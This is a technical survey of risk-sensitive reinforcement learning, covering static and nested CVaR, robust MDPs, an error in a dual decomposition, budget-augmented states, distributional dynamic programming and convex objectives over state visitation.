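$$V(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

The recursion works backwards, like the standard one, and needs no budget. In the example, it picks the safe option at Choice whatever came before, and gives this policy a value of 2. It gives the best static plan a value of only 1.81, although that plan's worst two thirds of runs average 2.38.

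So the nested value no longer has a plain meaning for the total return. For example, suppose two coin flips each pay 0 or 3. If the agent learns both results at once, the total is 0, 3 or 6 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its CVaR at level 1/2 is 1.5. If the agent sees one flip after the other, the total has the same distribution, but nested CVaR counts only the worse half at each flip and comes to 0. A sure payment of 1 is therefore better than the flips under nested CVaR and worse under static CVaR. With ten flips in sequence, the nested value depends only on the one run in 1,024 in which every flip pays 0, so a level of 1/2 is far more cautious than it sounds.

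Other nested risk measures share this defect. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), under fairly general assumptions, the entropic risk measure and its two limiting cases are the only nested measures whose value depends on the return distribution alone. Of these, only the mean and the worst possible return are coherent.

With static risk, an agent that reconsiders its plan partway through may no longer agree with it. Nested risk avoids this problem, but its α has no clear interpretation. Static risk is the natural choice for a company that runs the same controller thousands of times, since α is a share of its runs and the software won't revise the plan during a run. Nested risk suits a decision maker who can revise the plan at every step and would do so under a static objective.

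### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR can also be defined without reference to tails, as the lowest mean return an adversary can achieve by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. For the returns 0, 1 and 2 at level 1/2, the adversary doubles the probability of 0 to 1/2, leaves that of 1 at 1/2 and reduces that of 2 to zero. The mean is then 0.5, as before. Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case mean of this kind, as Grand-Clément explains, and the measures differ only in the set of distributions the adversary may choose from.

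*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to sequential problems. The adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any run may not exceed $1/\alpha$. With the two coin flips and α = 1/2, it can make the first flip certain to pay 0, but the product then reaches its limit of 2 and the second flip stays fair. The mean is 1.5, which is the static CVaR. Under nested CVaR the limit applies to each step separately, so the adversary can make both flips pay 0, which lowers the mean to 0.

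Risk aversion is connected to robust decision processes, in which the designer does not know the true transition probabilities and prepares for the worst ones in a given set. Grand-Clément shows that nested CVaR corresponds to a set from which an adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for every state and action. Dynamic programming works well with such sets, which are called rectangular. Static CVaR corresponds to a set whose constraints link all the steps of a run. Problems with such sets are hard in general, but the budget method solves the static CVaR problem.

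The equivalence implies only limited robustness to model error. The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an event with zero probability under the model stays impossible, and optimizing CVaR does not protect a robot against a hazard missing from its simulator. The size of the adversary's set also depends only on α, so it does not shrink when the model is estimated from more data.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the randomness of outcomes from uncertainty about their distribution. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution exactly. She could combine both uncertainties into a single distribution and take the CVaR of income under it. Or she could compute the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible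 distribution, then average the worst half of those results.

Merging the models before computing CVaR can give a different answer from treating them separately. Suppose two models are equally plausible, one with returns of 2 or 4 and the other with returns of 0 or 4, each with equal probability. The merged distribution has a CVaR of 1 at level 1/2. Taken separately, the models have CVaRs of 2 and 0, and the worse half of the models gives 0. Han and colleagues apply both layers at every step, which makes their objective nested. They also update the beliefs about the model as data come in, so caution about the model can fade while caution about chance remains.

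### An error in the dual decomposition

The adversary's view seemed to offer a better algorithm than the budget method. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had shown that the CVaR of a fixed policy splits up step by step: the adversary reweights the next states, and a state whose probability it multiplies by $\xi$ continues with level $\alpha\xi$ in place of α. Chow and colleagues turned this into a recursion for choosing actions. Written for returns, with $y$ for the current level, it is

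$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_\xi \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big\}.$$

The extra variable $y$ lies between 0 and 1, while the range of a budget depends on the rewards. A single table would also contain the best policy for every level. Chow and colleagues presented a proof of optimality, with error bounds for a grid of levels. Others built on the method for eight years, including researchers planning the motion of automated vehicles.

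Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found that the recursion can give the wrong answer however fine the grid. Their counterexample needs only one decision. The recursion also fails in a variant of the choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on 0 or 3. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the agent reaches Choice with nothing collected, and otherwise it receives 2 and stops. At level 1/2, the safe option has a CVaR of 1, since it returns 1 or 2 with equal probability. The gamble returns 0, 2 or 3, and its worst half (all the runs that return 0 and half of those that return 2) also averages 1. No policy has a CVaR above 1.

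The adversary may give Choice any probability $w$ from 0 to 1. It does best with $w=1$ against the safe option and with $w=1/2$ against the gamble. A real agent has to fix its behaviour at Choice before the adversary picks $w$. In the recursion, however, the maximum over actions at Choice is inside the adversary's minimum, so the agent can choose after seeing $w$. It can respond to $w=1$ with the gamble and to $w=1/2$ with the safe option, getting 1.5 in both cases. The adversary then does best with $w=3/4$, which gives 1.25, a value that no policy achieves.

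The recursion can get the policy wrong as well as the value. If the sure payment is 2.5 instead of 2, gambling has a CVaR of 1.25 and playing safe has a CVaR of 1. The recursion reaches Choice with a level of 3/4, where the two options tie, so it may return the worse one.

Chow and colleagues had in effect swapped a maximum and a minimum, which in general gives only an upper bound. Hau and colleagues note that Pflug and Pichler's result still holds for evaluating a policy fixed in advance, and that the budget method is unaffected because it swaps two maxima. A recursion over levels also works for VaR, which does not need an adversary.

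Godbout and Durand prove that no algorithm can fully fix this approach. They first explain the overestimates. A policy that depends on the level is evaluated correctly only if every history can be given a level that matches both the true worst-case reweighting and the policy's actions. In the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, the recursion's policy takes a certain action because the level is 1/2. But the worst case for that action puts all the weight on the state where the agent takes it, which makes the level 1, and at level 1 the policy would have acted differently.

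They then use the same process to show that no single level-dependent policy is optimal for every starting level. The process has one state with a real choice among three actions. The second action is best for starting levels below 0.375, the third for levels between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the first for levels above 0.6875. But the optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach that state with a level of 0.5, so a single policy would have to take three different actions at the same state and level.

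A single table indexed by the budget $b$ serves every risk level α, because its entries do not depend on α, which only determines the starting value of $b$. Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each level. That follows if the policy keeps track of the level, but not if it uses this table.

### Spreading the reward over the episode

The budget method has its own practical problems. The agent receives no reward until the end, when the shortfall is calculated, so it gets little guidance along the way. If the process never ends, the agent never receives that reward. Muni and colleagues show that a table of zeros is then a useless solution to value iteration, because no step gives any reward and each update leaves the table unchanged. The correct solution is unbounded, and the usual convergence guarantee covers only a narrow class of starting tables.

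Their remedy is to pay each gain in utility as it occurs, as with rewards on the full history. Here the gain is the part of the missing amount that the step fills in:

$$\tilde r = (c)_+ - (c - r)_+.$$

With a budget of 5 and rewards of 4 and then 3, the agent receives 4 and then 1, because reward beyond the budget does not improve the tail. The values are now bounded, value iteration converges from any bounded start, and budgets larger in magnitude than the largest possible return can be cut off.

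To store the table, Muni and colleagues round budgets to a grid with spacing $\Delta$, which changes the CVaR by at most $\gamma\Delta / ((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. The bound is pessimistic. For rewards between $-1$ and $0$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error below 1 would take about 400,000 budget values.

Muni and colleagues used 5,000 budgets in an experiment where a robot crosses a map, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater, and does not always move as intended. They computed policies for CVaR levels from 0.01 to 1 with both value iteration, which used a known model, and Q-learning, which learned from experience. They repeated each method with 10 random seeds and ran every policy 10,000 times. At low levels, both methods produced policies that had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters. Their results differed slightly at levels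 between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. Q-learning converged after about 50,000 iterations. It learns quickly for such a large table because the effect of a reward on the budget is known, so every observed move can update all 5,000 budgets at once.

The results support the theory on a small map. The experiments compare the two algorithms only with each other and with a risk-neutral policy, so they do not measure how much of the benefit comes from the earlier rewards. Neither algorithm has been tested with neural networks, which a large problem would need.

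### Policy gradients from the worst runs

For large problems, many researchers again use policy gradients. With $b$ at the current VaR, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = -\frac1\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[(b-G)_+\, \nabla_\theta \ln \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The update makes runs below $b$ less likely, in proportion to how far below they fall, and gives all other runs zero weight. At α = 0.05, only about 50 runs in a batch of 1,000 therefore affect the policy.

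Worse, the agent may never learn from its successes. Suppose an untrained agent fails in 90% of its runs, with a return of 0, and succeeds in the other 10%, with a return of 1. At level 0.05 the VaR is 0. No run falls below it, so the gradient is zero and the agent doesn't change, even though it has already found a way to succeed. Ido Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. Their remedy includes a curriculum that starts with an objective close to the ordinary mean, where successes count, and gradually moves to the desired level.

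In 2025, Harry Mead and colleagues proposed another remedy, keeping every run but capping its return at $b$. Since $b - (b-G)_+$ is the smaller of $G$ and $b$, maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall, and successful runs now count as above average. The cap still has to be chosen well, which is the same search over $b$ as before. If the cap were 0, the untrained agent's VaR, successes and failures would still look alike. Raising it to 1, the VaR of a good policy, gives the agent a reason to succeed more often.

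Muni and colleagues add that most gradient methods search only over policies that depend on the current state alone, which excludes the best plan in the Choice example. Giving the policy the remaining budget as another input removes this limit.

### Spectral risk measures

Some blindness to success comes from the CVaR objective itself, not the algorithm. In the Choice example, an agent that has received the 4 at the start is already outside the worst half of runs, so CVaR at level 1/2 does not distinguish between a final return of 5 and one of 7. A designer who cares most about the tail, but also about other outcomes, can weight the whole distribution.

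A spectral risk measure, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, does this with a function φ:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\varphi(G) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\, \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\, du.$$

The weights $\varphi(u)$ are non-negative and integrate to 1. They never increase with $u$, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. CVaR has a weight of $1/\alpha$ for $u$ up to $\alpha$ and 0 beyond it. Mixing CVaR with the mean keeps some weight on every outcome. Setting $\varphi(u) = 2(1-u)$ gives the mean minus the Gini deviation.

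Moghimi and Ku optimise these measures by alternating between two steps. For a fixed concave function $h$ of the return, they train a policy to maximise $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$, with the collected reward and the current discount as extra inputs. A second network learns the return distribution, and they use its quantiles to compute the $h$ that best fits φ. For CVaR, $h(G) = b - (b-G)_+/\alpha$, and the update sets $b$ to the VaR of the current policy.

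They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but the alternation can stop at a local optimum. In the Choice example at level 0.45, an agent that starts by always playing safe has a VaR of 1. With $b=1$, playing safe after a 0 remains the best response, so the agent never switches to gambling, which would raise its CVaR from 1 to 1.33.

Moghimi and Ku trained agents to trade an asset whose price fluctuates around 1, with a small cost per trade and a penalty for anything still held at the end. The agents were trained for CVaR at level 0.2 and tested on 10,000 simulated runs, with five random seeds. One of them reached about the same CVaR as a rival that reapplies the risk measure at each step to the distribution of the remaining return, but it had a higher mean return. The two agents also used different underlying algorithms, so this comparison alone is weak evidence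 about the effect of reapplying the measure. A second test changed only the risk measure, using exponentially decreasing weights φ. The step-by-step version was again more conservative and had a lower mean return.

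## Learning and optimising the whole return distribution

The return distribution of a policy determines its variance, its CVaR and any expected utility. Distributional reinforcement learning makes it practical to learn this distribution for every state and action, but choosing actions by a statistic of the learned distribution often leads to a policy that does not optimise that statistic.

### The distributional Bellman equation

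Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a fixed policy. Its distribution satisfies

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where the reward $R$, the next state $S'$ and the next action $A'$ are random, and the sign means that both sides have the same distribution. Taking expectations gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean. To compute the right side, a step called a backup, one multiplies the possible returns from each next state by $\gamma$, adds the reward, and mixes the resulting distributions according to their probabilities.

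The example agent receives 0 or 4 with equal probability and then, at Choice, picks a sure 1 or a gamble on 0 or 3. If it always gambles and there is no discount, the return from Choice is 0 or 3. A first reward of 0 leaves these values unchanged, and a first reward of 4 shifts them to 4 and 7. Mixing the two cases gives a return of 0, 3, 4 or 7, each with probability 1/4.

Over many steps, the number of possible returns can grow exponentially, so algorithms store an approximation. The quantile representation keeps $N$ equally likely values, at levels $\tfrac{1}{2N}, \tfrac{3}{2N}$ and so on. With $N=2$, the levels are 1/4 and 3/4. For the mixture above, any number from 0 to 3 is valid at level 1/4, and any number from 4 to 7 at level 3/4. The midpoints, 1.5 and 5.5, preserve the mean of 3.5, but the lowest values, 0 and 4, reduce it to 2. Both choices have a Wasserstein distance (the average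 gap between matching quantiles) of 1.5 from the true distribution. This distance is never more than the range of returns divided by $2N$, which is 1.75 here. The main alternative, the categorical representation, fixes a grid of values and adjusts their probabilities. It preserves the mean, but the designer has to know the range of returns in advance.

When the process is unknown, the agent can learn the quantiles from samples. When a sampled return is above the estimate for level $u$, the agent raises the estimate by a small step proportional to $u$. When the return is below the estimate, the agent lowers it by a small step proportional to $1-u$. These steps balance on average when a share $u$ of the samples lies below the estimate.

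For a fixed policy, repeated exact backups converge to the true return distributions. If the agent also improves its policy by choosing the action with the highest mean, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. For example, a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same mean, so the agent may switch between them after every update. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) presents the first algorithm that estimates the return distribution of one particular optimal policy. The algorithm penalises departures from a reference policy and gradually reduces the penalty's weight, called the temperature, to zero. The agent acts at temperature $\tau$ but estimates its values at a lower temperature $\sigma$. The action probabilities depend on the values divided by $\tau$, and the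 error in the values is roughly proportional to $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ must shrink faster than $\tau$ for the error's effect to vanish. With finitely many actions and a uniform reference policy, the agent ends up choosing uniformly among all optimal actions.

### Evaluating a statistic

Some statistics do not require the whole distribution. In 2019 Mark Rowland and colleagues called a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if a backup can compute their new values from the rewards and their values at the next step alone, in every process. The mean is closed by itself. The second moment needs the mean as well, because for a fixed reward $r$

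$$\mathbb{E}[(r+Z')^2] = r^2 + 2r\,\mathbb{E}[Z'] + \mathbb{E}[Z'^2].$$

Together the two form a closed set, from which the variance follows.

CVaR is not closed by itself. At level 1/2, a sure 0 and a gamble on 0 or 3 with equal odds both have a CVaR of 0. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 10, the CVaRs are 0 and 1.5, so the CVaR of a mixture cannot be computed from the CVaRs of its parts. Marthe and colleagues report that no larger closed set containing CVaR is known. They restate Rowland's theorem that, without discounting, every closed set of expected utilities uses the utility functions $x^\ell e^{\lambda x}$ for $\ell = 0, \ldots, L$ and some fixed $\lambda$, or combinations of them. With discounting, $\lambda$ must be 0, which leaves only the moments.

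For other statistics, one can propagate an approximate distribution and apply the statistic at the end. Marthe and colleagues bound the error of this method for an undiscounted episode of $H$ steps:

$$\text{error} \le L\,H^2\,\frac{\Delta_R}{2N}.$$

Here $\Delta_R$ is the range of a single reward, and $L$ bounds how much the statistic changes relative to a change in the distribution. For CVaR, $L = 1/\alpha$. The return has a range of at most $H\Delta_R$, so each quantile approximation adds an error of at most $H\Delta_R/(2N)$. Backups do not magnify earlier errors, so the total over $H$ backups is at most $H^2\Delta_R/(2N)$. Doubling the horizon therefore requires four times as many quantiles for the same guarantee.

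A test of the bound used a chain of 70 states with one action and a reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, at each step. This process is simple enough to compute the exact return distribution for comparison. With 1,000 quantiles, the bound on the Wasserstein distance was about twice the actual error. The errors in CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted, but the bound was looser, and the plot shows it rescaled by a factor of 5.

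### Which objectives exact planning can optimise

An agent that could store every return distribution exactly could plan backwards from the last step. At each step, it would compute the return distribution of each action, keep the action whose distribution has the best score, and use that distribution in the backup for the step before. Marthe and colleagues determine for which scores this procedure finds an optimal policy in every undiscounted finite-horizon process. Their proof has four steps.

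1. The score must satisfy independence. Suppose it prefers $A$ to $B$, but prefers a mixture of $B$ and $C$ to the same mixture of $A$ and $C$. A process can then lead to a choice between $A$ and $B$ with some probability and to $C$ otherwise. The procedure picks $A$ at the choice, although the plan with $B$ has a better score overall.
2. Adding the same amount to all returns must not reverse a ranking. If it does, a process can pay that amount first and offer the choice afterwards, and the procedure again picks the wrong action. The square root fails here, since it prefers the safe 1 to the gamble with nothing collected but not after a reward of 4.
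3. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous score that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expectation of some utility $f$.
4. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure return that is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or $h$. Adding $x$ to all returns must preserve this tie, so

$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\big(x+\varphi(h)\big).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h=0$ gives $\varphi'(0) = \tfrac12$ and

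$$\tfrac14 f''(x) = \varphi''(0)\, f'(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, $-f''/f'$, is therefore the same at every return. Only straight lines and exponentials have this property, so the score must rank distributions by their mean or by an exponential utility.

Ordinary dynamic programming already solves both of these cases, so learning the full distribution does not let exact planning handle any more continuous objectives. The theorem assumes a finite horizon, no discount, a continuous objective and a policy that depends only on the original state and the step number. Quantiles such as VaR are not continuous, but they are still excluded because they fail independence. Marthe and colleagues see the practical value of distributional methods in other benefits, such as more stable training of neural networks.

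### Why greedy CVaR fails

An agent that learns return distributions and always takes the action with the highest CVaR can miss the optimum for both static and nested CVaR. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows this with two counterexamples that use fair coins and a CVaR level of 0.4. Will Dabney and colleagues had proposed this way of choosing actions in 2018 for a family of risk measures, and others adopted it.

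In one example, heads on the first coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 0.1 and a second coin that gives 0 or 1. The worst 40% of the second coin's outcomes are all 0, so the greedy agent takes the 0.1. Its total return is then 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, and the static CVaR is 0.1. The better policy is to toss the second coin, which requires no memory and gives a return of 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, for a CVaR of $(0.25\cdot 0 + 0.15 \cdot 1)/0.4 = 0.375$.

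In the other example, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.1 and the two coins, which pay 1 unless both come up tails. The greedy agent computes a CVaR of 0.375 for the coins and takes them. Nested CVaR assigns 0 to the second coin and then to the first, so the nested optimum is the sure 0.1. The shortcut fails because it backs up whole distributions, as static CVaR requires, but chooses each action as if the episode started in the current state.

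Lim and Malik address this by starting from the VaR and choosing actions by the budget method's rule, but they still store only one distribution for each state and action, whatever the remaining budget. This is enough if some policy with the best static CVaR depends only on the current state, a limitation that *Beyond CVaR* (2025), by Moghimi and Ku, also points out. In general, the agent's later choices depend on the budget, so the return distribution does too. Lim and Malik's method converged in small problems, but they left a proof of convergence open.

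### Adding stock to the state

Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid this limitation by learning a separate distribution for every combination of state and stock. The stock starts at a value $c_0$ chosen by the designer, and each reward updates it to

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, repeated substitution gives

$$c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t).$$

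Suppose the target return is 2 and $\gamma = 1/2$, so the agent starts with a stock of −2. After a reward of 1, its stock is still $(-2+1)/0.5 = -2$. The agent is now only 1 short of the target in the original units, but later rewards count half as much, so it needs a return of 2 from the next step onwards. The agent can therefore use $c_t + G_t$ to judge the final outcome at any time, up to a factor of $\gamma^t$.

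Distributional dynamic programming, as they call their method, chooses the action with the best score for $c_t + G_t$ and backs up its whole distribution. For this to work, the objective has to meet two conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another at every state and stock, it is still at least as good when the state and stock are random.
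- Indifference to $\gamma$: multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ does not reverse a ranking.

Together, the two conditions guarantee that improving what happens after a step never makes the whole plan worse. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that both are necessary, and that they are also sufficient when the horizon is finite. For an infinite horizon with discounting, the researchers also require Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the scores of two distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between them. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ after $n$ rounds.

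Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures. It is indifferent to $\gamma$ exactly when, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\gamma x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

The table applies these conditions to several utilities of $x = c_0 + G_0$, where $c_0$ is minus the target if there is one.

| Objective | Utility $f(x)$ | Finite, no discount | Finite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
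|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | $x$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small shortfall below a target | $\min(x,0)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small distance from a target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small squared distance from a target | $-x^2$ | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| High probability of exceeding a target | 1 if $x>0$, else 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| Exponential utility | $1-e^{-\lambda x}$ | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |

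CVaR itself is not indifferent to mixtures, but the budget method turns it into a shortfall objective with a search over the starting stock.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, remove the condition on $\gamma$ for finite horizons. They keep a separate policy and return distribution for each step, and convert $c_t + G_t$ back to the units of the first step before scoring it. Exponential utility then works with discounting, and a mean-variance objective does too, with a search over the starting stock. The discount also no longer has to be a power of $\gamma$. It can be hyperbolic, for example, giving a reward after $t$ steps weight $1/(1+t)$, which makes the agent more patient about the distant future than the near future.

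A grid with six targets at increasing distances illustrates this. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a risk-neutral agent goes to the second target, where the reward is 0 or 70, while a strongly risk-averse agent with exponential utility goes to the fourth, where the reward is always 20. Under hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent goes to the nearest target, where the reward is 0 or 40, and the strongly risk-averse agent goes to the farthest, where it is 30 or 40. The same change in discounting can therefore lead an agent to choose a nearer or a farther target, depending on its attitude to risk.

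### Reduction to an ordinary reward

If an expected utility meets the condition on $\gamma$, an ordinary reward on the enlarged state can express it. Ávila Pires and colleagues extend a construction by Bowling and colleagues. With $f(0) = 0$, the reward is

$$\tilde r_{t+1} = \alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t),$$

and its discount is $\alpha$. In the discounted sum, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves $-f(c_0)$ and a last term $\alpha^T f(c_T)$. By the condition on $f$, this last term equals $f(\gamma^T c_T)$, the utility of the starting stock plus all reward up to step $T$. The new return is therefore $f(c_0+G_0) - f(c_0)$. (For an infinite horizon, the proof again requires a Lipschitz utility.)

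For the agent that should collect exactly three apples, the construction without discounting gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three and −1 for each later one. A designer could have found this reward by hand, but the formula also covers less obvious cases, including a reward that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin designed in 2011 for models of hunger and other bodily needs.

Conversely, no reward on the enlarged state can reproduce an objective that isn't an expected utility or isn't indifferent to $\gamma$. For nearly all the applications in their paper, ordinary dynamic programming with stock would thus have the same optimum as the distributional version. Learning the distribution adds flexibility, because an agent that knows the return distributions of several policies can score all of them under a new objective without further training. At each state and stock, it can then follow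 the policy with the best score. Under the conditions above, the resulting policy is at least as good as any of the original ones.

### Experiments in gridworlds and Pong

To test the approach with neural networks, Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN. It receives an image of the state and the stock, and predicts at least 100 quantiles of the return for each action. It adds the stock to each quantile, applies the utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility. The starting stock varies at random during training, so one agent learns to handle many targets.

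The gridworld experiments used 4 by 4 grids, with 30 training runs per agent and 200 test episodes per setting for each trained copy. In a grid with one cell that gives a reward of 2 and another that gives −1, the agent had to produce requested discounted returns between −8 and 7. The average error was at most 0.15. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and a single rewarding cell, the agent learned to wait until discounting had reduced the reward to the requested amount, and the error was zero to two decimal places.

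For CVaR, the agent chose a safe exit at low levels and more often chose a risky one at high levels, without retraining. But some runs returned 0, which is a poor result at any level. In those runs, the agent had picked its starting stock from slightly wrong estimates, so all actions appeared equally good and it moved at random. Meanwhile, its negative stock grew in magnitude with every division by $\gamma$, until no future return could make up for it.

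Another grid tested the optimistic counterpart of CVaR, which averages only a chosen fraction of the best returns and suits searches where one excellent result makes up for many failures. The riskiest path has three cells that each give a reward of 1.5 or 0, so it yields the maximum return of about 4.5 with probability 1/8. With the fraction set to 0.01, the agent reached this maximum in about 1/8 of runs. It ended with nothing in only about 3% of runs, compared with the 12.5% expected from staying on the path. Once a cell gives 0, the agent can no longer reach the maximum and all actions have the same score, so it moves at random and often wanders onto a safer path. With fractions near 1, where the agent should have been almost risk-neutral, its mean return was 2.6 against an optimum of 2.99.

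The agent did worst when it had to collect a minimum amount of reward as fast as possible. For a minimum of 1, the best policy takes at most 8 steps, but the agent took 11.6 on average. With a minimum of −6, it could take a shortcut of 3 steps that lost reward but still met the minimum, yet it rarely did. The objective multiplied any shortfall by 50, so small errors in the predicted distribution had large effects. Raising the factor to 500 should hardly have changed the best behaviour, but it made the agent even more cautious.

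In the video game Pong, the agent had to finish with a requested discounted score instead of winning by as much as possible.

| Requested score | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the failure at 4 to a lack of training data with such high scores. They had to edit the data to get any of these results. The stock doesn't affect the game, so they could replay each recorded sequence with a different starting stock and recompute the later stocks. They also cut episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds. At $\gamma = 0.997$ and 15 actions per second, a point after 25 seconds changes the discounted score by only 0.32, and a point after a minute by 0.07.

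Discounting therefore both inflates the stock and makes late actions almost irrelevant. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which limits an expected utility of an agent's accumulated costs, adds the undiscounted stock to the state instead, because this worked better in its experiments.

The experiments show that one network can handle many targets and risk levels. They leave open whether the network has to predict distributions, because they don't compare it with an ordinary agent that sees the stock and receives the equivalent reward.

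### Objectives that are not expected utilities

With a finite horizon and no discount, distributional dynamic programming can optimise at least one objective that no reward on the enlarged state reproduces. This objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain to be non-negative, and 0 otherwise. A guaranteed return of 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed return of −1 scores 0, but every mixture of the two also scores 0, however small the chance of −1. An expected utility would score the mixtures strictly in between. The practical gain is small, because maximising the probability of a non-negative return, which is an expected utility, finds a policy that scores 1 whenever one exists. When none exists, all policies score 0 and are equally good under the original objective.

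For infinite horizons with discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that every Lipschitz objective that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility, so their guarantee covers only expected utilities in this setting. They leave open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary. If it is not, some discontinuous or very steep objective might still qualify, but they know of no example.

Many other objectives violate indifference to mixtures, which is necessary even for finite horizons. Suppose an agent has to match the return distribution of an expert whose return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sure 0 and a sure 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of them matches it exactly. An agent with one decision between 0 and 1 therefore has to randomise, while a greedy rule picks a single action. CVaR and mean-variance objectives avoid this problem because they reduce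 to an expected utility once the starting stock is fixed, which leaves only a search over that one number. Distance from a spread-out target distribution can't be reduced in this way.

Moghimi and colleagues' theorem drops the condition on $\gamma$ but still requires indifference to mixtures. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest policy gradients for the remaining objectives, because policy gradient methods can adjust action probabilities directly and do not need a best action at each step. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) learns return distributions by policy gradient.

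## Convex objectives over state visitation

Exploration, imitation and safety limits all concern how an agent divides its time, so a designer can state them as functions of the occupancy measure. A convex MDP is the problem

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{K}} f(d),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the polytope of achievable occupancy measures and $f$ is convex. Many papers maximise a concave utility $F = -f$ instead, which is the same problem. Papers on "general utilities" also allow functions that are neither.

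| Task | Function to minimise | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | $-r\cdot d$ | Yes (linear) |
| Reward with a cost limit | $-r\cdot d$, subject to $c\cdot d \le C$ | Yes |
| Even exploration | Negative entropy of the visited states | Yes |
| Imitation of an expert with occupancy $d_E$ | $\lVert d-d_E\rVert^2$ or $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\Vert\,d_E)$ | Yes |
| Diverse skills with occupancies $d^1, \ldots, d^m$ | Minus the average of $\mathrm{KL}(d^z\,\Vert\,\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is their mean | No |

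Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise.

If the process is small and fully known, ordinary convex optimisation over $\mathcal{K}$ solves the problem. Otherwise the agent has to learn, and the usual reinforcement learning methods do not apply directly. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, explain that the Bellman equation fails because the objective is no longer a sum of rewards. How much a visit to a state is worth depends on how often the agent visits that state and perhaps others, so a state has no value of its own to back up.

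### From tangents to a game

A convex function never falls below its tangents and touches one of them at each point, so it is the maximum of its tangents. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ with slope $\lambda$ is $\lambda x - \lambda^2/4$. At $x=3$, the tangents with slopes 4, 6 and 8 have heights 8, 9 and 8, and the highest equals $3^2$.

The amount subtracted, $\lambda^2/4$ here, is the Fenchel conjugate of the function:

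$$f^*(\lambda) = \max_x\,\{\lambda\cdot x - f(x)\}.$$

It is the most by which the line $\lambda x$ through the origin rises above the curve. Lowering the line by this amount makes it just touch the curve. With many variables, $\lambda$ is a vector with one slope per state-action pair, and

$$f(d) = \max_\lambda\,\{\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues substitute this into the convex MDP:

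$$\min_{d\in\mathcal{K}} f(d) = \min_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\max_\lambda\,\{\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\} = \max_\lambda\min_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\,\{\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\}.$$

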